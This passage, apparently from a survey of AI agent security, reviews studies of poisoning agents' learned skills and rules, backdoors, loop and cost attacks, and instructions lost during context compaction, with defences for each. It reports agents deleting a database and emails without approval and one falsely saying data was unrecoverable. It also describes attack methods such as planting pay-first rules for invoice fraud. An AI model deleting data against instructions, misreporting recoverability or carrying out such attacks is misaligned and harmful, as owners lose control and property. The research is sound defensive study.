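Das and colleagues tested four ways to stop the attack at an earlier step. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with retrieval of past text, and the last column is the average across seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% |
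| Stop saving once the agent has read outside content | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each record to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending once outside content, or a record derived from it, is in the session | 0% | 71% |

The last defence doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and the researchers prove that it works if the program correctly tracks the origin of every record. However, under this defence the assistant can no longer read an email and reply to it in the same session without the user's help.

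This rule would make the web agents that Yang and colleagues studied even less useful. An email assistant can lose its send tool for one session and still be useful, but a web agent can leak data by opening an address, so the rule would have to restrict its browsing. Storing only the user's messages suits a web agent better, although it would then forget the paper prices it had found along with any instructions on the page.

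## Poisoned experience that becomes a skill or a rule

Besides recording what happened during a task, some agents work out why it went well or badly and write a general lesson for later tasks. An attacker who controls part of that experience can lead the agent to write a harmful lesson in its own words. This is called adaptation hijacking, and five studies from 2026 show different ways to do it.

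### From an attempt to a reusable lesson

In the office assistant, learning might work like this:

1. The assistant attempts a task, such as paying a supplier that has just changed banks. The program keeps a record of the run, called a trajectory, with the request, the tool calls and their results.
2. An automatic test, a user's reaction or the model's own opinion determines whether the attempt counts as a success.
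3. A model reads a batch of trajectories and outcomes and extracts a lesson, such as "phone the supplier before paying a new account".
4. The program stores the lesson as a rule in memory or as a skill.
5. When a similar task comes up, the program loads the lesson and the assistant follows it.

An attacker with no access to the store can still influence the first three steps by submitting tasks, planting content that the agent reads during an attempt, giving false feedback, or adding trajectories to a pool that several agents learn from. The agent then writes the resulting skill or rule to the store itself. A general lesson is more useful to the attacker than a single false record because it applies to tasks the attacker never saw.

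### True cases and a harmful rule

In *OEP* ("obsessive experience poisoning"), Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) poisoned agents with experience that is correct where the agent learns it but wrong where the agent reuses it. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't see or edit the agent's memory. The agent applies the same lessons to all its users.

The attacker chooses an unusual method, m, and looks for a rare task, t, on which it works. The pair has to meet two conditions, where ε is a small number:

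    m solves t correctly
    average success of m on ordinary tasks < ε

The attacker then adds a severe consequence of not using the method, and submits several such cases.

Suppose the office assistant normally phones a supplier before paying a new account, and a dishonest employee wants it to stop.

1. The employee describes a real case. A supplier's old account closed on a Friday afternoon, the assistant paid the new one at once, and the account was genuine. The employee adds that waiting for a phone call would have stopped a delivery and cost the firm its largest customer.
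2. More cases follow, with other suppliers. The account is genuine every time.
3. The assistant reviews the batch and writes a rule: if a payment to a new account is urgent, pay first and phone afterwards.
4. A month later, an accomplice sends an urgent invoice with a false account number, and the assistant pays it.

Anyone who checked the cases with the suppliers would find that the accounts were real. But the batch leaves out the cases in which a phone call exposed a fraud, so the generalisation is wrong even though each case is accurate.

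Wang and colleagues' model of this effect can be written as follows, with α as the share of the batch that the attacker planted:

    apparent success = α × (success on planted cases) + (1 − α) × (success on ordinary cases)

If paying at once is right in every planted case but in only 10% of ordinary ones, it appears to succeed 28% of the time in a batch with 20% planted cases, and 100% of the time in a batch of only planted cases. In the experiments, likewise, a small share of planted cases had little effect, and the attack worked best when they made up the whole batch.

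### What OEP measured

The researchers planted ten cases for each kind of task, then tested the agent on 350 school maths problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that needed tools. The table shows results for GPT-4o in an agent built with LangChain, a software kit.

| Task | Learning without an attack | Learning after OEP | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 92.9% correct | 38.6% correct | 59.1% |
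| Medicine | 85.7% correct | 44.9% correct | 52.0% |
| Tool use | 1.16 steps per task | 2.83 steps per task | 71.9% |

In maths and medicine, an attack succeeded if it caused a wrong answer that the agent wouldn't otherwise have given. In tool use, it only had to cause extra steps, such as checking the weather before booking a flight to an indoor meeting. These steps waste money, but the agent still completed 87.7% of the tool tasks.

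On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6% in maths and from 93.1% to 69.4% in medicine. Wang and colleagues had added the learning skill to OpenClaw themselves, so these figures are not from a standard installation.

They also argue that more capable models may be more vulnerable. The maths attack succeeded 30.6% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 59.1% on GPT-4o. But its success rate was between 53% and 60% on all four larger models they compared, so the pattern depends heavily on one small model.

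The attack's success came mostly from the invented consequences. Without them, the unusual solutions had a success rate of only 14.6% in maths. Unlike the solutions, the consequences are untrue. In one planted case, the researchers made up a trip in which a hurricane strands a traveller because the agent booked a flight without checking the forecast. An agent that learned only from outcomes it could confirm, for example in the airline's records, would have rejected the case. The study is therefore good evidence that a plausible story gets past a reader who looks for errors, but weaker evidence that checking the facts is useless.

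The instructions for extracting lessons may also have helped the attack. They told the model to act as a safety analyst reviewing incidents, which probably encouraged it to write cautious rules.

An LLM auditor that screened inputs and memories for false, illogical or malicious content reduced MINJA's success rate in maths from 68.9% to 14.9%, but reduced OEP's only from 59.1% to 40.3%. The auditor's instructions mentioned rare-case rules disguised as general principles, but it probably also needed ordinary cases to compare such rules with.

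Summarising strengthened this attack, although it had weakened the zombie payloads. When the agent read the planted cases without extracting a rule, the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time in maths and 34.3% in medicine, less often in both than when the agent extracted one.

### Hostile records rewritten as skills

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that turn records of past runs into skills. The attacker plants a hostile record in the material the agent learns from, perhaps through a shared pool. The record shows an agent doing something harmful under a harmless-sounding description, such as sending private files to an outside address as a "backup".

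One of the office assistant's records might show it preparing a month-end report and then "archiving" the supplier list on an outside server. The extraction step drops the details of that month and writes a skill for closing the accounts that ends with the upload. If the manager later deletes the record, the skill remains because the program stores skills separately.

The researchers wrote 65 records with disguised harmful actions, 65 with similar actions in openly malicious language, and 20 harmless ones. They gave the records to two systems: SkillX, which distils several small skills from each run, and Anything2Skill, which compiles documents into longer ones. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, extracted the skills, chose between them and judged whether they were malicious.

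| Measure, for disguised records | SkillX | Anything2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Records that the judge flagged | 98.5% | 100% |
| Extracted skills that the judge flagged | 11.4% | 44.4% |
| Attack tasks that triggered a malicious skill | 56.2% | 89.2% |

The disguise helped the records get through extraction as well as past the judge. Anything2Skill made skills from 41.5% of the disguised records and from none of the openly malicious ones. Harmless names also made the judge less likely to flag skills. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 36.7% when it saw only their contents, but 10.0% when it also saw their names and descriptions. A reviewer should probably read a skill's steps before its description.

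The fall in the flagged share from 98.5% to 11.4% may overstate how well extraction hides an attack. SkillX made 264 skills from 65 records, about four per record, and some of those skills could be harmless parts of a harmful run, such as logging in. If only one skill per record was harmful, the 30 flagged skills could be up to 46% of the harmful ones, and extraction would still have hidden more than half.

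A bigger problem with the trigger rates, including the 56.2%, is that they leave out skills that escape detection. The study counted a task as triggered if the agent selected a skill that the judge or a search for risky patterns flagged. This would explain why a review that blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned skills left just one of 15 attack tasks triggered. The study doesn't establish that the skills that escape detection also cause harm, although in a small follow-up the model wrote code with dangerous calls in three of four poisoned tasks.

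The test libraries also drew a far larger share of their skills from hostile records than most real libraries do. Hostile records produced 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX library and all 30 in the Anything2Skill library. Because the Anything2Skill library offered so few alternatives, 95% of harmless tasks run with it also retrieved a malicious skill.

Ying and colleagues tested whether the skills remain after their source records are deleted by running 25 attack tasks on SkillX before and after deleting the hostile records. Skills triggered in ten tasks before the deletion and eight after, which gives the paper's 80% persistence rate. Deleting the records didn't change the skills, so the small drop is probably random variation in which ones the model chose. The sample is tiny, but the skills' persistence follows from the design, because deleting a record can't remove a skill if nothing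 links the two.

### Teaching an agent through its tasks

In SkillJack, the researchers inserted the hostile records themselves. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) describes an attacker who only submits tasks, and the agent produces the hostile records while carrying out those tasks. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In the paper's example, the phrase "legacy reconciliation" in a spreadsheet request makes the agent finish the requested edit and also replace the payment account on an invoice.

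The attacker's requests do three things:

- They include contrasting examples, which accept the extra action when the trigger is present and reject it otherwise.
- They ask the agent to state the rule before acting, so the trajectory contains it in plain words.
- They repeat the rule across different tasks, so it looks like general knowledge worth keeping.

Luo and colleagues tested two learning systems, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, with four models on three kinds of task. The attack's average success rate ranged from 45.6% to 70.6% across combinations of system and model, counting only runs in which the agent also did the user's task correctly. With the weakest model, the attack succeeded 45.6% and 51.1% of the time on the two systems through tasks alone, compared with 51.7% when the rule was written directly into the skill. Lack of access to the skill therefore reduced the attacker's success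 rate only slightly.

Even with only five hostile trajectories in a batch of 40, the attack succeeded 39.4% of the time. After up to five later rounds of harmless learning, the success rate was between 42.2% and 46.7%, with no steady decline.

However, the tested actions were mild. The agent added a marker to its answer or copied a code from the task into a spreadsheet cell. A model might be less willing to learn a rule that changes payment details.

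Some agents also learn from practice tasks, and outsiders may be able to contribute some of these. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds practice tasks with their reference answers. The attacker can't see the victim's skills or trajectories, but knows how the agent learns and can rehearse the attack on a copy.

In the rehearsals, such an attack failed easily because the rule has to enter a skill, the agent has to load that skill, the model has to follow the rule, and the result has to be what the attacker wanted. An automated attacker that revised its tasks based mainly on final success had an average success rate of 28.8% across eight combinations of system and task, with no successes in three of them. One revision raised the share of test tasks in which the rule entered a skill from 40% to 80%, but the agent then never loaded the skill.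 Lin and colleagues built another attacker, BadEvolve, which identifies the stage that failed and undoes revisions that make things worse. They report that it substantially outperforms the alternatives.

### Harmful code that the agent copies for itself

A coding agent can learn from other people's code as well as from its own attempts. In *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes malicious skills in a shared library and surrounds the harmful code with what looks like compulsory boilerplate. The agent reads the five skills most similar to its task as examples and writes a new tool, copying in both the boilerplate and the harmful code. It then runs the tool and saves it. A malicious skill from a marketplace does harm when an agent runs it, but this attack works even though the agent only reads the published skills.

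The researchers planted eight malicious skills among 232 harmless ones and tested six models on 153 software tasks. Depending on the model, the agent copied the pattern into a new skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, adding 31 to 64 malicious skills to the original eight. Nearly all the copied code ran and contacted the researchers' test server, which is much more direct evidence of harm than SkillJack provides. Without the boilerplate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks.

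The copies can then serve as examples for later tools. Wu and colleagues describe the spread with a formula from epidemiology:

    ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the agent copies the pattern after seeing it, q is how often a typical copy appears among the examples in one round, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. If ρ is above 1, each copy leads to more than one new copy on average, so the infection can keep growing.

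The researchers removed the original eight skills after the first round. At least four rounds later, Qwen3-Coder-Next was still copying the pattern in 68% of tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had copied it most readily at first, was back at its baseline. DeepSeek wrote narrow tools that later tasks rarely retrieved. The formula explains the process better than it forecasts it, and had wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would spread, because it ignores copies competing for the same five places.

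The set-up also helped the infection spread, because the agent had to write a new tool for each task and new skills replaced half the library every round. When new skills replaced only a quarter of the library, the infection in DeepSeek did not grow.

A four-line system prompt warning that names the features of the boilerplate and tells the agent not to copy them cut copying to at most 1.8% in the main tests. Disguised versions of the boilerplate didn't get around this warning. A general warning to be careful left the rate above 30%. The specific warning hasn't been tested against an attacker who optimises the boilerplate to evade it.

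### What signed approval guarantees

Wu and colleagues' other proposal is to quarantine new skills so that the agent can't retrieve them until a trusted curator signs them. This doesn't depend on the model's judgement. They prove mathematically that if nobody can forge a signature and the curator controls admissions, the agent will almost never retrieve an unapproved skill that it wrote. The proof holds for every model and every form of boilerplate.

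The guarantee covers spread from copy to copy but not the first infection. A curator could sign a malicious skill that came from outside, and every task that retrieved it could then produce a new copy. The guarantee also doesn't stop a copy from running before quarantine. In a separate test, a filter kept every infected skill out of the library, but the harmful code still contacted the test server in 49 of 153 tasks.

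The researchers also considered serving only skills signed by trusted publishers. They list the infection rate under this defense as zero "by construction" because they assume the attacker can't sign anything, so the figure doesn't measure how well signing works in practice.

Security therefore depends on the curator spotting planted skills, which is hard. None of the four detectors in the study reliably separated them from harmless ones. One code scanner caught 85% of the agent's infected skills, but only 7% after a change to a single line. The agent also can't reuse anything it learns until somebody has reviewed it, which removes much of the benefit of learning automatically.

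### Feedback that changes the model

All these agents learn by changing text or code while the model stays the same, but developers can also use feedback to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a single user could exploit this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a false answer and an ordinary one, then upvotes the false answer or downvotes the ordinary one. If the developer later trains the model on those ratings, it becomes more likely to give other users the false answer, even without the attacker's prompt. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news.

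In May 2025, OpenAI said that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as one of the training signals for a GPT-4o update, which it had withdrawn because the model flattered users too much. That was an accident, but it shows that user ratings can affect a product that millions of people use. Developers usually train on such data in batches and can filter it first, so one person's ratings may be removed or outweighed by others. Learning through files can take effect much sooner, as in Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant that creates and maintains its own skills.

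### Drift without an attacker

An agent can also learn harmful habits from experience that nobody has poisoned. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) found that agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests and introduced insecure tools during ordinary learning. Suppose suppliers thank the office assistant for fast payments, and the manager complains whenever it delays a payment to make a phone call. The assistant could learn to pay first and phone afterwards, which is the same rule the dishonest employee wanted.

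A rule's wording therefore can't show whether anyone planted it. An experiment can distinguish an attack from an accident by also letting the same agent learn from harmless experience. In the OEP tests, harmless learning raised maths accuracy from 90.6% to 92.9%, so drift doesn't explain the fall to 38.6% under attack. Luo and colleagues' backdoor never appeared after harmless learning.

EVOMAL's highest measured copying rate was 86.7%, for Qwen3-Coder-Next when the attacker tailored the planted skills to a family of testing tasks. This result is less impressive because the rate was still 46.7% in a control with the boilerplate and harmful code removed, and there were only 15 tasks.

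The owner of a real agent has no such control. The cause still matters, because correcting the rule may be enough if it arose by accident, but an attacker can plant it again.

### Testing, tracing and undoing a lesson

The simplest defence is to test a lesson before adopting it. OEP's maths rule would fail such a test, since the agent would solve about 46 of 50 ordinary problems without the rule and about 19 with it. For the tool-use version, the test would have to count steps as well as correct answers.

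Backdoors are much harder to find through testing. On tasks without the trigger, Luo and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by only three to five points compared with harmless learning, a drop that a small test could easily miss. The attack worked even though SkillOpt already chooses revisions by how well they do on tasks set aside for testing. Testers could look for actions that nobody requested, but only a test containing the trigger would reveal them.

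Wang and colleagues tested two ways to challenge a lesson before the agent saves it. Searching for a wider range of cases reduced OEP's success rate in maths from 59.1% to 37.4%, and having several agents debate the lesson reduced it to 28.9%. Neither defence would be enough for a rule about payments.

Another option is to watch what the agent does after it learns a skill. Ying and colleagues' monitor blocked actions that matched a list of risky patterns. It stopped all 15 attack tasks on SkillX, but 85% still triggered on Anything2Skill, whose skills described the same actions in different words. Adding patterns for the missed wording cut this to 20%, though the researchers chose those patterns after seeing the failures.

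If each skill keeps links to the records it came from, deleting a hostile record can also suspend the skill, which would counter SkillJack's main advantage. A program could also use the links to count how many people's experience supports a rule, and apply a lesson from one employee only to that employee's tasks until others had confirmed it. This would hinder OEP's attacker, although someone with several accounts could fake the confirmation. For EVOMAL, the program would have to log which examples the agent had read when it wrote each tool.

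Rollback means restoring an earlier version of what the agent has learned. It is more reliable than waiting for new experience to correct a bad rule, since Luo and colleagues' backdoor survived five rounds of harmless learning. But the owner has to know when the problem began. If the pay-first rule appeared in March and the owner discovered the fraud in June, restoring February's version would also discard three months of useful lessons. With a record of where each rule came from, the owner could remove the rules that came from the hostile cases and keep the rest.

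Neither method recovers money or makes a stolen password secret again, so payments to new accounts still need a bank rule that the assistant can't learn to skip.

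## Loops, wrong actions and lost instructions in a single agent

An attacker can harm an agent's owner without getting the agent to steal anything. If the office assistant opens the same email a hundred times, or tidies the supplier list when it should be paying invoices, the invoices go unpaid and the firm still pays for the model. Agents also fail in these ways by accident, which makes such attacks harder to recognise.

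### An attack that aims at malfunction

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, gave an early account of attacks that stop an agent from doing its job. The attacks take two forms. In an infinite loop, the agent repeats an action until it reaches its step limit. In "incorrect function execution", it takes an action that is harmless in itself but has nothing to do with the task. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses and knows only a few of the things it can do. Those are easy to guess, since an email assistant, for example, can almost certainly send email.

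The agent is allowed to take every step in such an attack. The hundredth call to open an email looks the same as the first, so a check that examines one action at a time finds nothing wrong. The harm comes from repeating an action too many times or from taking one that does not fit the task.

Zhang and colleagues had the model inspect each request before acting on it. When they asked whether the request was harmful or broke a policy, the model flagged 83.7% of attacks meant to cause direct harm and all of those meant to steal data, but none of the loop or wrong-action attacks. They then asked whether the request was designed to cause a malfunction. The model flagged 20% of the loop attacks and still none of the wrong-action attacks, and its detection of direct-harm attacks fell to 42.7%.

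### The emulator study

The researchers used an emulator to test many agents without building them. A second LLM simulates the tools by generating plausible results. The emulator covered 144 test cases and 36 toolkits. The researchers added the attack to the end of the user's request and measured how often the agent failed its task.

| Model | No attack | Loop attack | Wrong-action attack |
|---|---|---|---|
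| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% | Not reported |
| Claude-2 | 10.5% | 88.1% | Not reported |

The attack columns include tasks that would have failed without an attack, so the wrong-action attack added only about 11 points to the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models resist better, which fits the results for the two GPT models. But good performance without an attack didn't guarantee resistance, since Claude-2 failed less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo without an attack and much more often with one.

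The wrong-action attack may have done poorly because GPT-4 chose the irrelevant actions automatically. The researchers also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for analysing data files, and wrote the wrong actions for these by hand. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on the Gmail agent and 90% on the data agent, similar to the loop attack's 90% and 85%.

All these figures are for attacks in the user's own request. Someone who types such a request mostly spoils their own task, although the company running the agent pays for the wasted computing. Attacks through outside content worked far less often. The loop attack succeeded 20% of the time and the wrong-action attack 60% when placed in an email that the Gmail agent read. Neither ever worked when placed in a data file.

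All attacks through memory failed. The researchers left a successful loop attack in the agent's conversation history and gave the agent ten new instructions, all of which it handled normally. False records placed directly in memory also had no effect. The agents appeared to ignore their memory unless a task required it. These results are consistent with the later successes of MINJA and similar attacks, whose records closely match the requests that retrieve them.

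The success measure is also weak because each agent judged whether it had completed its own task, and an attack that disrupts an agent's reasoning may also impair that judgment. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and say mistakes were rare, but they give no error rate.

### Loops and costs in newer agents

Most agent frameworks now let developers set a maximum number of steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches a program's code, without running it, for paths that can repeat model or tool calls with no effective limit. The tool flagged 74 cases in 6,549 public code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

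That is only 0.7% of the repositories. However, the review counted the tool's false alarms but not the loops it missed. The tool also doesn't cover agents that keep trying without progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code.

Developers sometimes leave out a limit on the loop or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. In one confirmed case, the program keeps calling the model as long as the model's output includes a request for another web search. The code contains an exit, but only from an inner loop, so the model's output determines when the outer loop ends. An outsider who can influence that output might keep the outer loop running.

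Long loops get expensive quickly because the model rereads the growing history at every step. If each step adds d tokens, n steps make it read about

    d × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step, 10 steps come to 110,000 tokens and 100 steps to about 10 million. Ten times as many steps therefore cost about 92 times as much, before any discount for text the provider has already processed.

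An attacker can run up costs even if the agent finishes its work. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool that draws the agent into a long series of calls but still lets it reach the correct answer. In tests on six models, monitors of the agent's output and actions rarely flagged the attack. A user who checks only the answer would see no sign of it until the bill arrives.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of cost attack on newer models, using simulated tasks, mostly in customer service. The table shows average token use with Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack. The paper's defence, described below, gives the agent a budget it can't renew.

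| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 |
| Up to four 128 KiB blocks of useless text | 274,700 | 212,800 |
| One 512 KiB tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 |

With this model, the false timeouts raised token use by only 22% but cut the share of completed tasks from 76% to 43%. Four errors are too few to produce a very long loop, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would behave if a tool never stopped failing.

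### Fifty steps at 98%

Random sampling can make an agent fail in one run and succeed in the next even when nobody has interfered. Always choosing the most likely output doesn't remove all the variation, because the output can still vary with how the server batches requests (*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, 2026). A different action early in a task can change everything the agent reads afterwards.

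Even small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. For 50 steps at 98%,

    0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so it would complete only about 36% of its tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If it noticed and repaired half its errors, the success rate would rise to about 60%. Errors also tend to cluster. An assistant that misreads one supplier's invoices may get several steps wrong on those and none on the others, so more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. Correction only helps if the mistake is reversible, and noticing a misdirected payment one step later does not recover the money.

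At the usual 95% confidence level, one successful test shows only that an agent's true success rate is at least 5%. It would take 59 successes in a row to show that the rate is at least 95%. Yet *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds that benchmarks for agents that operate a computer mainly report single runs.

Researchers who repeat their tests use two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent completes at least once in k attempts, and passᵏ is the share it completes in all k attempts. An owner who uses an agent to pay suppliers every week needs passᵏ. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that passᵏ would equal the single-run success rate raised to the power k if runs were independent, but that real runs often deviate from this figure.

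In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), an agent that diagnoses the causes of system failures, using a model called Luna, solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three runs. A comparison based on one run could therefore pick the wrong agent. If every case had the same 69% chance of success in each run, the agent would solve 33% of them all three times. The published figures imply that it solved at least 45% all three times, because the runs, like repeated attacks, aren't independent.

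Switching to Sol, a stronger model, increased the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Stronger models aren't always this much more consistent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which reliability didn't improve as fast as capability.

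Consistency can also mean making the same mistake every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each analytical task. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the agents never got every decision right in all three attempts, mainly because they repeated the same failures. GPT-6 Astra was much steadier on tasks labelled "stop", solving each one in all three attempts or in none.

An owner can still use inconsistency as a warning sign. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. Agents that chose similar tools in a similar order each time were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for those whose choices varied more. Hard tasks may cause both the variation and the errors, so forcing an agent to repeat the same sequence might not make it more accurate.

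### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. On 18 July, Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had deleted his entire database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one a live application uses, and called this unacceptable. Neither of the two first-hand accounts suggests that an attacker was involved.

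The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that the database could not be restored. In a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable data.

The accounts from that week don't establish why the agent deleted the database. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking" and reports that it rated the severity of the disaster at 95 out of 100. The model generated these statements when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, so they are weak evidence of what caused the deletion. NDTV reports that Masad promised a full investigation.

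### The inbox that was too large

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory and owner of the agent in the second incident, did suggest a cause. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and told it not to act until she said so. According to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

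Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent began deleting emails without approval. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show Yue telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands. In a post quoted by ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

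Yue blamed compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to make room in the context window. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. Her diagnosis is plausible, but it is only her own. When another user suggested the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all those she could find. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out.

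The damage is also uncertain. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. TechBriefly adds that the agent later saved a rule against bulk email operations without approval. A saved rule is safer than one that exists only in the conversation, but the agent still has to load and obey it.

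### Rules that don't survive a summary

Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated the inbox incident with the open model gpt-oss-120b in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They gave an agent 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

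No session contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 of the 100 did afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so 30% is a rough estimate. The experiment still shows that Yue's explanation could be right.

Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Losing the rule therefore explains much of the problem, but a model can also break a rule it has just been given.

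Summaries tend to lose rules because they are written to help the agent continue its task. An instruction such as "Wait for my approval" doesn't describe progress on the task, so a summary can omit it and still look complete. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept an average of only 17% of such rules. Marking a rule as important helped, but in one set of tests even the best combination of wording and summariser preserved only 38%.

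Frontier models also lose rules during compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

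Ordinary tests can easily miss this. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, made little difference to the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues argue that an agent can recover lost details of its work by rereading its files, but not a rule that existed only in the conversation.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction summarizes their conversation. Seven models received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. They never complied with the request when they could see the full conversation, but complied 30% of the time after compaction. In an analysis of five of the models, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary omitted it and in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it.

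Compaction increased violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but increased violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6, probably because training already discourages breaking those norms. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Three agents each broke the rules in 7% to 13% of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it.

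### How an attacker could benefit

An attacker who can make an agent read a document could deliberately make it forget a rule. A very long document can trigger compaction, and the attacker can include text telling the summariser that the rule is outdated or wastes space. If the office assistant has to ask before paying a new account, the attacker could send the long document first and the false invoice afterwards.

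Chen's simplest versions of this attack did no better on average than ordinary compaction, with violation rates of 26% and 28%. Choosing the most effective wording for each model worked much better. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a long hostile document led to violations in 40% of cases without the attack's instruction and 65% with the best version of it. However, these tests used very short summaries, and someone still had to make the forbidden request.

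A competitor could trap a company's customer service agent in a loop to run up the company's costs or keep the agent too busy to serve anyone else. Zhang and colleagues also passed their attacks from one agent to another. If an agent regularly gets stuck or picks the wrong tool, its owner may mistake a deliberate attack for another glitch.

### Limits, approval and undo

A step limit stops endless repetition if it covers the whole loop and retries don't reset it. It doesn't prevent wrong actions, since deleting a database can take a single step. A low limit also interrupts legitimate long tasks, but raising it allows more waste.

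The defence in *Bounded Autonomy* limits tokens as well as steps. Before each model call, a program outside the agent calculates the most tokens the call could use and reserves them, refusing the call if the budget can't cover it. With q as the reserved amount, c as the amount actually used and H as the total budget,

    c ≤ q for every call, so the sum of all c ≤ H

All retries of an interrupted task share one fixed reserve instead of each getting a new budget. This guarantee holds only if the agent cannot bypass this program, and it limits resource use but does not ensure that the task succeeds. With four blocks of useless text, the protected agent used 22.5% fewer tokens but completed only 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without protection. With false timeouts, it used 5.1% fewer tokens and completed slightly more tasks than without protection.

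Lost rules need a different fix. Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out the user's standing rules and add them to each new summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen's Constraint Pinning copies the rules back word for word after every compaction. It eliminated violations in the main tests, but violations returned in 17% of cases when a fake message claiming to be from the system's operator withdrew the rule.

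Both methods still depend on the model following instructions. The delete tool in the recreated inbox experiment worked without approval, just as the office assistant's payment tool might. If the tool itself had required the user to press a button before it ran, it would have blocked every unauthorised deletion, whatever the summary contained. Owners also need a stop button that ends the program, because a message telling the agent to stop may not work.

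Reversible actions limit the damage when these checks fail. After the Replit incident, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases and better ways to restore data, according to Fortune (2025). He also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. Lemkin's experience suggests testing the restore function instead of asking the agent whether it works.

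An email assistant can likewise move messages to a trash folder that it has no permission to empty. Payments and outgoing emails are harder to reverse, so the office assistant could hold them for an hour, giving the manager time to cancel.

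## Failures that spread between agents

Agents that work together read each other's messages and files, so one agent can build on another's mistake. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six OpenClaw assistants fail.

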